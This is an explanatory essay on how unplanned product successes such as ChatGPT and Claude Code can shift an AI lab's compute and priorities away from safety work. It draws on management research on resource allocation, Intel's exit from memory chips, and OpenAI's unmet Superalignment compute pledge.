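# How an unplanned product success can reorient an AI lab's safety priorities

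## Two product successes that their labs did not plan

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as research organisations whose founders feared what the technology might do, and both now sell AI products at very large scale. Each owes much of its rise to a product that did far better than people inside the company expected. OpenAI's was ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022, and Anthropic's was Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025. Scholars of business strategy have long argued that a company's direction follows its money, staff and equipment, often before its leaders change the official plan. If that holds for AI labs, a surprise hit can change how much a lab does about safety even when nobody there decides that it should.

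A lab's most expensive resource is compute, the chips and chip-hours it divides among training, research, safety work and serving customers. Chip time used to answer customers is not available to researchers. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported from OpenAI's own documents that the company expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, compared with $89 million on staff. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its personnel costs.

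A safety commitment is a stated promise about resources, testing, release conditions or pausing, which a lab makes to limit harm from its models. The main kinds are:

- Resource pledges, which reserve money, staff or compute for safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people.
- Tests before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards, so the company has to find out what a model can do before it lets customers use it.
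- Promises to pause or slow down, usually with a condition attached. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as accepting outside evaluators inside the company on its own account, but slowing development only if the whole industry does.
- Governance rules, which settle who can weigh safety against profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that can elect a majority of the board.

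### OpenAI's business before ChatGPT

OpenAI had been selling access to its models for about two years when ChatGPT came out. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would publish its research and share its technology. Training large neural networks soon cost tens of millions of dollars, and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, and his colleagues concluded that a nonprofit could not keep pace with Google and Meta. In 2019 they created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. It later invested another $2 billion, which was not public until Fortune reported it in January 2023.

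The company also had a product group. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?*, the manager who ran the group's engineering recalled joining in October 2020, when the group was "brand new", and looking forward to building APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. By 2022 developers could use GPT-3, its successor GPT-3.5, and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

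OpenAI expected just under $30 million in revenue for 2022, while the costs in the documents that Kahn saw add up to about $545 million. The company had investors, a sales channel and product staff, but it did not yet have anything that the general public wanted to use.

### The launch of 30 November 2022

The chat interface came out of research. Kahn reported that early in 2022 an OpenAI team was looking for a better way to get language models to do what users asked. It was using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and a conversation supplies a steady stream of feedback. The first outside testers did not take to the chatbot because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions but found that it lacked the right training data.

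Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that Altman and his colleagues had decided the previous autumn to shelve the general chatbot, but reversed the decision in November after the specialised versions failed to catch on inside the company. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the magazine.

The reasons for releasing ChatGPT at that moment are less clear, because the accounts differ. In January 2023, Kahn, drawing on Brockman, described the decision as almost a last resort. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman remembered it more as a rehearsal. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had finished training in about August 2022, and he wanted OpenAI to practise serving a language model to the public before releasing it. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense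 of ChatGPT*, Briefly's extract from an article in The Atlantic, reports that some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. Altman went ahead anyway, hoping to beat a competitor to market and see how ordinary people would use it. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though it described the timing as a coincidence. These reasons may all be true. In every account, the company's leaders made the decision and knew the product well, rather than junior staff releasing a side project without their managers noticing.

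OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to attract so many users. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT free during a "research preview" and asked for users' feedback. Altman described it on Twitter as "very much a research release". Internally, the company called it a "low-key research preview", and managers told staff not to frame the release as a product launch.

One employee told Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic about a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Their November 2023 passage, which Willison (2023) reproduced, relies on one person's recollection, but it fits with Brockman's remark to Stratechery that OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use the chatbot before its release. Some colleagues were more hopeful. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story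 of how ChatGPT was built*, that the private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it.

Hao and Warzel also found that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. But Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that everybody at the company had tried to break the model, that outside groups had done the same, and that trusted users had early access. Both accounts can be true if staff tested the model without knowing when, or whether, it would be released.

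The team prepared for ChatGPT as it had for earlier models, because it saw little that was new. ChatGPT was a tuned version of GPT-3.5, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". John Schulman, a cofounder, told Heaven that to be released, ChatGPT should be better than InstructGPT and the other language models already in use on factual accuracy and other safety issues. It seemed a bit better in what Schulman called "our limited evaluations", so the team released it.

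Brockman announced a million users within the first five days, at least ten times the highest bet. Facebook had needed ten months to reach that number. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". Brockman told Stratechery that everything that could break under the load did break, and that the login page was one of the worst bottlenecks. OpenAI was also running the model on fairly inefficient code. The research side had better code, and a group of engineers dropped what they were doing to move it into the product.

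The surprise was much more about demand than technology. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability. But now a very large number of people with no technical training could type a question and get an answer. A release standard that compares one model's outputs with another's has no obvious way to account for this wider access.

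### Money, rivals and a longer list of problems

The consequences came quickly. In January 2023 Microsoft expanded its partnership with OpenAI in a deal worth as much as $10 billion in new capital. OpenAI opened a waiting list for a commercial version of ChatGPT and forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, with the chatbot as the lure for customers. It also had a new cost, since Altman put the computing bill at "single-digit cents" for each interaction, and there were now millions of people interacting. The staff grew from around 300 in January to about 770 in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. (Brockman told Stratechery that he saw no direct causal link between ChatGPT's success and that crisis.)

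Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" in response to ChatGPT and released its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

ChatGPT did not cause all of this. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and had already invested $3 billion, and the fundraising was under way when the chatbot appeared. OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 anyway, and Brockman had expected that model to be the one that took off. A reasonable guess is that the launch sped up, by some months, a commercial expansion that OpenAI's leaders already wanted, and made it much larger. The launch also turned OpenAI, which before November 2022 had sold models to programmers, into a company that ran a consumer service. By September 2026, Brockman was saying the service had a billion users.

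The people responsible for the model's behaviour noticed the difference within weeks. Heaven interviewed them about three months after the launch, and they described reviewing the worst outputs users had found, discussing how to fix each one, and adding successful "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to the training data. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems "bubble up and become critical", and the team wanted to solve them as soon as possible. Agarwal also said that the staff now knew they were building models "so that they can be turned into products", which added pressure because a search engine and a playful chatbot need to behave differently.

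OpenAI's staff were still working on safety, repairing real faults that users ran into. But the order in which they worked on problems now depended partly on what the public happened to find.

### Claude Code

In the Stratechery interview, Brockman conceded some truth in the complaint that OpenAI had been late to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. Anthropic had built such a system earlier, with a tool that began as one engineer's experiment.

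Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. The new company had a safety team before it had a product. When Mike Krieger arrived as chief product officer in May 2024, product and engineering together still had only about 30 people, according to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*.

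Boris Cherny, an engineer, joined that September. Cherny confirmed to Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, that nobody had asked for a coding product and that Cherny had only been trying to learn how Anthropic's API worked, using a program that controlled the music on a computer. Within days Cherny gave an early version to teammates, and the next morning one of them was already writing code with it.

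*Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a summary of Cherny's recollections, reports that the first internal announcement got two "likes". Engineers across the company then took up the tool without being told to. Cherny told Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had asked, "Hey, are you forcing engineers to use this?"

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a "research preview," the same modest label that OpenAI had used. The phrase comes from the launch video, which a blog later transcribed as *Introducing Claude Code, from Boris Cherny and Cat Wu* (2026). By Cherny's account, the tool was not an immediate hit outside the company. Use rose sharply in May 2025, when Anthropic made it generally available and released stronger models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, to run it.

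Claude Code then grew very fast. About three months after general release, its run-rate revenue (the current month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was above $500 million and its usage had grown more than tenfold, according to Gergely Orosz's *How Claude Code is built* (2025). Run-rate revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025. Anthropic gave that figure when it announced that it was buying Bun, a company whose software Claude Code relied on, and in the same announcement it described Claude Code's origins as "an internal engineering experiment". The Hans India's *From Side Project to Powerhouse* and the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) later put run-rate revenue at $2.5 billion. PitchBook's analysts considered Claude Code a better protection against competitors than the models' lead on benchmarks.

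Willison's *Anthropic acquires Bun* compares Claude Code's $1 billion run rate with Anthropic's total, which rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $5 billion in August and $7 billion in October. On those figures, Claude Code brought in roughly a seventh of the company's revenue by late 2025, and it was earning as much as all of Anthropic had at the start of the year.

In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported annualised revenue of $47 billion, higher than any earlier figure, from customers using Claude "to write code and do other work and personal tasks". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and Franzen both reported that the prospectus Anthropic filed that October gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year before. Mowshowitz put revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion.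 The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from Claude Code. Neither Nolan nor Franzen gives a separate figure for it, and the $2.5 billion is probably too low for the second half of 2026, since PitchBook described the number as still growing and the company's total has multiplied since the previous autumn. Claude Code revenue also excludes what software firms pay Anthropic to run their own coding assistants on its models. The safest conclusion is that Claude Code showed Anthropic how much customers would pay for an AI that writes software, and that the company has since grown mostly by selling that general kind of work.

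### How far "unplanned" fits

Both stories probably exaggerate how unexpected the success was. Companies benefit from a story of humble beginnings, and people who remember being astonished may forget colleagues who were not. ChatGPT's case is better documented, because the launch post and Altman's announcement were published on launch day. Even these need some care, since a company can use the label "research preview" to lower expectations about a product with known faults. Altman's announcement also predicted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal", so he foresaw the direction, though he was wrong about how fast it would happen.

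The unplanned part of ChatGPT's success was its scale. OpenAI's leaders chose to release a chatbot, had a company ready to sell it, and expected its successor to matter enormously. They had not planned for a million users in the first week or for the resources needed to serve them.

Claude Code was unplanned in a different way. No manager asked for it, and the chief executive learned of its appeal from his own engineers' behaviour. But Cherny built it as part of his job in Labs, an experimental group in which, by his count, five people produced Claude Code and several other tools. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026) describes the group's job as exploring where AI capabilities could become useful products, and where products could produce signals for improving the models. Anthropic was also already trying to make its models good at programming. The company had funded exploratory work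 without knowing what products would result. By the time of the public release, it had months of evidence from its own staff that the tool worked, which OpenAI, with its 200 paid testers, did not have.

OpenAI's team judged ChatGPT's safety risks for the use they had in mind. "As a research preview", Agarwal told Heaven, "it felt fine", and that view was defensible given what they knew in November 2022. Five days later they were responsible for a product used far more widely than they had planned, with the same staff, chips and safety plans. Anthropic had more warning and a stronger founding commitment to caution, but it too had set its priorities when it was a much smaller company with little to sell. It now warns investors in its prospectus that employees who joined for the safety mission may leave if they feel the company is not living up to it.

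## How spending decisions from below come to set a company's strategy

Engineers across Anthropic were using Claude Code before customers could buy it, and no manager had asked for it. Since 1970, management scholars have studied how people commit time and money to a project before it enters the official plan. That year, Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School published a study of how one large chemical company chose which projects to fund. *Resource Allocation Process* (2013), Manukonda's review of the research that followed, recounts that Bower spent two years observing the company's offices and other sites. He found that much of the choosing happened lower in the company, before a proposal reached the finance committee. People had commonly assumed that these decisions were simple budgeting exercises carried out in the boardroom.

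Robert Burgelman of Stanford extended this account in the 1980s into the Bower-Burgelman model. It distinguishes a company's stated strategy, what its leaders say it is trying to do, from its realised strategy, the pattern in what it does. The two can diverge because many people in a large company commit its resources at the same time, and most of them are not its leaders.

### From a proposal to a strategy

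A project starts with what Bower called definition, in which someone close to the customers or the technology sees a problem or an opportunity and works out a technical design, its cost and its likely return. Manukonda notes that managers tend to start projects when their circumstances keep them from meeting the company's expectations.

The project then needs impetus, and getting it is more political. A middle manager has to take the proposal to the people who control the money, staking their own reputation on it. A manager who backs several failures will find it harder to get a hearing for the next idea, so middle managers choose carefully, considering how their own superiors will judge them. If nobody will sponsor a proposal, top managers may never learn that it existed.

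Top managers influence these choices indirectly, through the structural context, meaning the budget rules, measures, rewards and reporting lines that shape which projects get support. If a company promotes people for increasing sales, its middle managers will look for projects that promise sales. In *Strategy Is Destiny*, based on twelve years of research inside the chipmaker Intel, Burgelman also includes recruitment, the socialising of new staff and shared principles of behaviour in the structural context. The historian Alfred Chandler argued in 1962 that a company's structure follows its strategy. Bower's evidence from the chemical company suggested that structure also shapes strategy, since it affected which projects got money, and those projects added up to the strategy.

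To explain how a company ever comes to do something that its own rules do not reward, Burgelman first divides projects into two kinds. An induced initiative fits the current official strategy, and it can be enormous. Designing a new microprocessor costs Intel hundreds of millions of dollars, and the factories cost billions, but everyone understands why the company is doing it. An autonomous initiative falls outside the official strategy when it begins. It usually starts small and combines the company's existing skills in a way that its leaders had not thought important.

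An autonomous initiative may look poor on the company's usual measures, because managers designed those measures for a different business. To survive, it needs backers who can persuade top managers to change their idea of what the company does. Burgelman calls this process determining the strategic context. In his account, top managers can legitimately amend the official strategy only once they are reasonably certain that the new business is viable, so they write a strategy to fit something that has already succeeded. He also recommended this order. At a 1993 scientific meeting, covered in Stanford University News Service's *Balancing tradition with innovation main task for managers*, he said that "a declared strategic transformation has to be preceded by internal experimentation and selection".

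Most autonomous initiatives run out of resources and die, which studies of famous successes can hide. Mirabeau's doctoral thesis, *From Autonomous Strategic Behaviour to Emergent Strategy* (2009), is useful because it includes failures. It followed the support organisation of a large telecommunications company from 1997 to 2006 and traced seven autonomous projects. Five, including a multilingual call centre and a tool for tracking customers' installed equipment, became part of the company's realised strategy. The other two, a customer advocacy scheme and a plan to move some work on optical products to India, faded away. In Mirabeau's account, the last component of success is embedding in the structural context, which means that the company's ordinary rules and measures support the project and it no longer depends on a champion.

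### Intel's exit from memory chips

The best-known case in this research is Intel's change from making memory chips to making microprocessors. Intel began in 1968 with the idea of storing computer data on silicon. Its early success came from dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. Its 1103 DRAM chip was a hit, and for a few years Intel had nearly all of the market. Burgelman (1991) wrote in a teaching case, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*, that the company had historically viewed itself as "the DRAM company".

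Microprocessors, which carry out a computer's instructions, began as a sideline at Intel. From 1970 a small team worked on one for a Japanese calculator. Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*, which quotes at length from the memoir of Andy Grove, one of Intel's first employees and later its chief executive, reports that most of the memory developers worked in a new building in Oregon. The microprocessor designers worked at a remote site, in a corner of an older production plant they shared with the manufacturing staff.

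Both products needed space in Intel's factories, which make chips in batches on thin silicon discs called wafers. Intel needed an allocation rule to divide this scarce capacity between them. Its rule was to maximise the margin per wafer, so capacity was supposed to go to whichever product earned the most from each disc.

To illustrate such a rule with invented numbers, suppose a factory can process 1,000 wafers a month and its planners fill the most profitable orders first. In the first year, memory earns more per wafer than processors, and memory customers want 800 wafers, which leaves 200 for processors. Then foreign competitors push down the price of memory while computer makers start paying more for processors, so the planners fill processor orders first. Customers want 500 wafers of processors in the second year and 800 in the third, which leaves 500 and then 200 for memory.

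| Year | Margin per memory wafer | Margin per processor wafer | Memory wafers | Processor wafers | Memory's share of total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $500 | 800 | 200 | 83% |
| 2 | $400 | $700 | 500 | 500 | 36% |
| 3 | $100 | $900 | 200 | 800 | 3% |

Memory's share of the factory has fallen from four-fifths to one-fifth, though nobody has proposed leaving the memory business. The planners have simply applied the same rule three times. The chief executive could still sincerely call the firm a memory company. By the third year, though, restoring memory's 800 wafers would cost the firm $480,000 a month, since each of the 600 extra memory wafers would earn $800 less than the processor wafer it replaced. Anyone who wants to follow the official strategy now has to defend it as an expensive exception to the planners' rule.

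The example works only if the same equipment can make either product and managers can compare the products on one scale. Under those conditions, the rule lets market results guide the company's choice between products. Burgelman's 1991 paper on the Intel fieldwork, *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation*, examines how this kind of internal selection and selection by the market can together explain whether a company survives.

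In 1978 Intel released a processor that IBM's new personal computer division adopted, and the IBM PC sold far better than IBM had expected. By 1983 customers were pleading with Intel for parts. Intel's memory business did badly over the same years. Hewlett-Packard's managers reported that Japanese memory chips were consistently better than American ones. Grove recalled obtaining a memo in which a Japanese competitor told its sales force to quote 10% below Intel's price and to keep going until they won. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 80% in the 1970s to between 2% and 3% by 1984, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*.

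Intel's output changed before its leaders changed their minds. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) describes the company at the end of 1984, when DRAMs had been a minor part of its product mix for five years but it still believed they were critical. By the figures usually given, memory chips made up only about 5% of Intel's sales by the time it left the business, but took about a third of its research spending.

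Those last two numbers differ because factory capacity followed margins, while research money followed what managers believed about the company. Grove compared two of these beliefs to religious dogmas. One was that Intel needed memory as its "technology driver", because engineers perfected each new manufacturing process on memory chips, which were easier to test, before using it on anything else. The other was that customers wanted a supplier with a full range of products. Neither belief was silly, and both gave managers a reason to keep paying for memory research however little the chips earned.

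### The late decision

Intel could afford its losses on memory while processors sold well, but they began to hurt when orders collapsed in mid-1984. Managers argued for about a year over whether to build a giant memory factory, invent something the Japanese firms could not copy, or retreat to a profitable niche. Then, in the middle of 1985, Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chairman and chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw the two of them out. Moore said he would get Intel out of memories. Grove asked why they should not do it themselves.

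Even then the change was slow. The head of the memory business could not accept it and eventually took another job. His replacement stopped research on new products but persuaded Grove to let the group finish its current work. Intel therefore went on developing a chip that both men knew it had no plans to sell. Intel told its staff about the exit on 10 October 1985, according to the company history quoted in The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*. Customers hardly reacted. Most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that Intel had taken a long time. Grove found that the memory developers in Oregon had also expected the exit before he did, and some were relieved.

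Grove's memoir describes two leaders finding the courage to make a painful decision, but in Burgelman's account, the company had largely changed course before they made it. The two accounts explain different parts of what happened, so it would be a mistake to choose between them.

 

The margin rule shrank Intel's memory business until the company could survive without it, but closing the business and ending the research took an order from top management. Rumelt adds that a profitable and growing processor business made the exit easier. Accounts differ on whom Grove discussed the exit with. Rumelt says it was Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, but in Grove's own memoir it is Moore.

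Intel's leaders also played an active part in these years. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019) describes how upper management pushed through a fundamental reform once it recognised that weak manufacturing threatened the company's survival. Production engineers adopted Japanese technologies and procedures at their superiors' direction. Top managers were also responsible for the structure that included the margin rule, and they could have replaced the rule with one that protected memory.

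Burgelman's theory gives less guidance on what top managers should do during such a change, and Mollona (2017), in *How visible is the visible hand of top management in strategic renewals?*, tried to fill the gap with a computer simulation that turned the Intel account into equations for a large firm with an old business and a new one. Under the model's financial rule, all the available money should go to whichever business earns the higher return on its assets. The model moves spending only gradually towards that target, because at Intel a good deal of money kept flowing to the old business after the new one was clearly more profitable. If *A* is the old business's share of spending, *a* is the target share (1 or 0) and *τ* is the adjustment time, then *A* changes at a rate of (*a* − *A*)/*τ*. With a hypothetical adjustment time of four years, a firm that had been spending everything on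 the old business would still be giving it about 47% of the money three years after the new one began earning the higher return.

The simulated firm also sets aside some of its earnings as slack, resources the core business has not claimed, and uses part of it to fund the new business. Mollona found that the timing of this funding mattered more than the size of the reserve. The outcome also depended on how quickly top managers lowered their expectations of the old business and how quickly they acted on the change. The simulation shows that the same basic process can produce different results under different managers, but it cannot show that real firms behave this way.

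### BellSouth and U S WEST

Because Intel is a single case, we can't know what would have happened there under a different rule. In 1996, Tomo Noda and Joseph Bower came closer to answering that kind of question by comparing BellSouth and U S WEST, two of the regional companies created when the American telephone monopoly AT&T broke up in 1984. Both started with similar businesses and skills and faced the same new opportunity in mobile telephones.

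BellSouth's early results were encouraging, its managers could make a good case for more money, and the company's commitment grew. U S WEST's early results were more disappointing, and its commitment shrank. Noda and Bower concluded that companies allocate resources in repeated rounds, and that the results of one round usually influence the size of the next. Manukonda adds that the study also highlighted the influence of the capital markets.

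A series of modest budget changes can create a large gap between projects. Suppose a company gives two projects $100 million each, then raises a project's budget by 30% after a good year and cuts it by 20% after a bad one. If the first project has four good years and the second has four bad ones, the first will have about $286 million and the second about $41 million, a seventh as much.

The study compared only two companies, and they differed in their territories and top managers as well as in their early results, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed. Bower was also testing a model he had helped create. Still, the matched start rules out some easier explanations, such as one company being older or having inherited a different kind of business.

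### How well the model fits AI labs

Intel's drift away from its stated strategy saved the company. If its planners had protected the memory business out of loyalty to the official plan, Japanese competition might have destroyed Intel as it destroyed other American memory firms. Burgelman contrasted Intel with IBM, which he thought had kept selling mainframes to business customers because that was its official strategy: "They lined up the troops and marched them off a cliff". The danger he saw in autonomous projects that "run amok" was that a company would spread its resources too thinly to survive.

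The model describes how resources move, but a separate argument is needed to show whether the move is good for anyone outside the company. Intel had never promised anyone that it would make memory chips forever, whereas a frontier lab's stated strategy includes promises meant to protect other people. Burgelman's definition of official strategy covers the "core values that help determine what the company will and will not do", alongside products, skills and financial goals. If success leads top managers to rewrite a strategy, they may rewrite those values too. The same process that freed Intel from a failing product could lead a lab to weaken a safety commitment that was still worth keeping.

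The model may also fit small companies less well, because Bower and Burgelman built it on large, established ones. Burgelman says that a small company easily keeps its actions in line with its strategy because it has only a few key people, who know each other well. Anthropic's product side was still that small shortly before work on Claude Code began, and a proposal had to pass through hardly any layers of management. Other research that Manukonda reviews suggests that these layers matter. Walter Kuemmerle compared start-ups with established companies and found that extra layers of middle managers led to political conflict over investments. Both labs have since grown, so the model probably fits them better now than it did when their hit products appeared.

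Strong founders are a harder problem for this bottom-up model. In what Burgelman calls an internal ecology, initiatives from many levels of a company compete for resources. In what he calls the rational actor model, one leader sets a course and gets everyone to follow it at once. Intel was an internal ecology in its years as a memory company, but under Grove it came to resemble the rational actor model, which Burgelman considers rare. (The same discipline later tied Intel so closely to the personal computer market that it struggled to build other businesses, which Burgelman calls co-evolutionary lock-in.) A lab whose founders still run it may be closer to Grove's Intel than to the Intel of 1980. If so, the founders could hold it to a safety plan that the market did not reward, or change its direction without any push from below.

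The biggest spending decisions at a lab are also too large for a middle manager to make. Thomas Eisenmann and Bower found that top managers may need to step in when a project needs more money, knowledge or appetite for risk than division heads have, especially in a turbulent industry. Buying the chips to train a frontier model is surely such a case. Manukonda notes that when leaders bypass the normal process, their own biases can lead to bad decisions, and they may miss what people lower down know.

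ChatGPT and Claude Code are only partly autonomous initiatives. ChatGPT fits the description less well, because OpenAI's leaders chose to launch it. Claude Code is closer, though it came from a group that Anthropic had set up to look for products. Middle managers, who are central to Bower's account, hardly appear in the published story of how Claude Code spread.

Burgelman's distinction between tactics and strategy fits ChatGPT better. He calls an action tactical if its outcome has little effect on what the company is free to do afterwards, and strategic if it commits resources in a way that is hard to undo. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview that it could have withdrawn, which was close to a tactical move, but the public's response made it a strategic one.

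Most of these studies look back at companies after the outcome was known, and they rely heavily on managers' memories of what they thought at the time. Burgelman accepts that an evolutionary account can explain a result that it could not have been used to predict. An outsider therefore cannot use the model to predict whether a particular lab will drift, or how far.

The point about allocation rules holds up despite these objections, because it does not depend on the age of the company or on where a product came from. If a lab's staff allocate its compute by expected revenue, capacity will move towards a popular product without anyone deciding to change the lab's priorities. Safety research would lose compute under such a rule because it earns no margin, much as Intel's memory chips lost wafers. Labs may not allocate compute this way, though, since their founders have the power to set a different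 rule.

Noda and Bower's finding about repeated rounds may carry over best. It depends only on a company looking at results before deciding what to spend next, which founders do as readily as anyone. ChatGPT's first months gave OpenAI and its investors a very good result. Safety work seldom produces results that are so easy to show, since its best outcome is often that nothing goes wrong.

An AI lab also seems likely to rewrite its official strategy late, as Intel did, though Intel's example is a reason for caution about the timing. Because Intel saw itself as a memory company, it protected its memory researchers' budget for years after its factories had moved on. A lab that believes it exists to make AI safe could protect its safety researchers in the same way, even while most new chips and staff go to products. Grove explained, "We persevered because we could afford to." After the orders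 stopped in 1984, Intel's protection of memory research lasted about another year.

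## The contest for computing power and staff inside a lab

Intel's planners could weigh memory chips against processors because both used the same wafers. An AI lab faces a similar choice with each hour of chip time, which it can use to serve customers, train the next model or test a safety idea.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how easily a lab can move chips from one job to another. On 7 August, the company restricted where its staff could run Astra, a model in development, because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the next week the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the loss, so the total for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%. The company concluded that compute "remains valuable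 and flexible" and that its researchers will find other uses for chips they cannot use as planned.

Most of a lab's chips can do most of its work, so a jump in customer demand makes chips scarcer for everything else. Chip-hours are not perfectly interchangeable, though, because newer chips do more in an hour and training a large model takes thousands of chips wired closely together.

Suppose a lab rents chips at $2 an hour and has more than its customers need. A safety experiment that takes 100,000 chip-hours costs the lab $200,000. Then one of its products becomes unexpectedly popular, demand exceeds the lab's computing capacity, and every chip-hour could bring in $6 in subscriptions. The rental bill for the experiment is the same, but running it now also means giving up $600,000 in revenue. Training the next model becomes more expensive in the same way, but managers can expect a better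 model to earn the money back, which they often can't expect of a safety experiment.

The product also eventually pays for more chips. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), and the research group Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget. With growth this fast, a safety team could get more chip-hours every year even as its share falls. But new data centres take time to build, so in the weeks after a product takes off, the lab has to manage with roughly the chips it already has.

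### Chips borrowed from research

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users rushed to turn their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman said the company's GPUs, the graphics processing units that run AI models, were "melting" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*). OpenAI limited how many images people could make and delayed the feature for non-paying users. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in under an hour.

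Altman said two months later that OpenAI had been forced to "do a lot of unnatural things" to free up chips, including borrowing compute from research and slowing down some features (Okemwa, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*). A second article by Okemwa quotes him as adding that OpenAI did not have hundreds of thousands of GPUs "spinning idly".

Altman's statement is unusually direct evidence, because he made it on the record as chief executive and had no obvious reason to invent it. But he spoke of research in general, so safety researchers may have lost a lot of compute or none, and he did not say how many chips moved or for how long.

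A longer-lasting shift began in December 2025, when Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT. According to Dataconomy's summary of a Financial Times report, the teams behind OpenAI's video and image generators had limited resources, and several projects outside language models ended. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the newspaper that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research and that combining research with products speeds up learning. Video researchers were therefore at the same disadvantage as safety researchers working on the control of future AI systems, because neither group was improving ChatGPT that quarter.

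### The 20% pledge

OpenAI had already tried to protect one kind of research from this competition. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that over four years it would put 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" into solving the problem.

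The team's plan depended on that compute. It wanted to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and run it at vast scale to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Outside researchers could not easily do this work. OpenAI has since said that labs like itself are uniquely placed to pursue alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. Leike seemed pleased with the offer at the time, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

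OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the 20% of computing power the company had promised it, according to six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller amount through its regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

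The quarterly budget may explain much of this. Managers have to honor a four-year promise in sixteen successive budgets, each time with newer and more pressing requests in front of them. Bower's point about sponsors also fits, because Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its compute. In November 2023 he voted as a board member to fire Altman, and after Altman came back, Sutskever never returned to work at the company.

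Five of the sources said the trouble with compute got worse after the boardroom crisis in November, but another said it had affected the team from the start. If requests for compute were already failing before November, the boardroom fight can't be the whole explanation, and ordinary competition for chips becomes a more likely cause.

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote in a series of posts that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he also urged those who stayed to "ship" the cultural change he thought OpenAI needed. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

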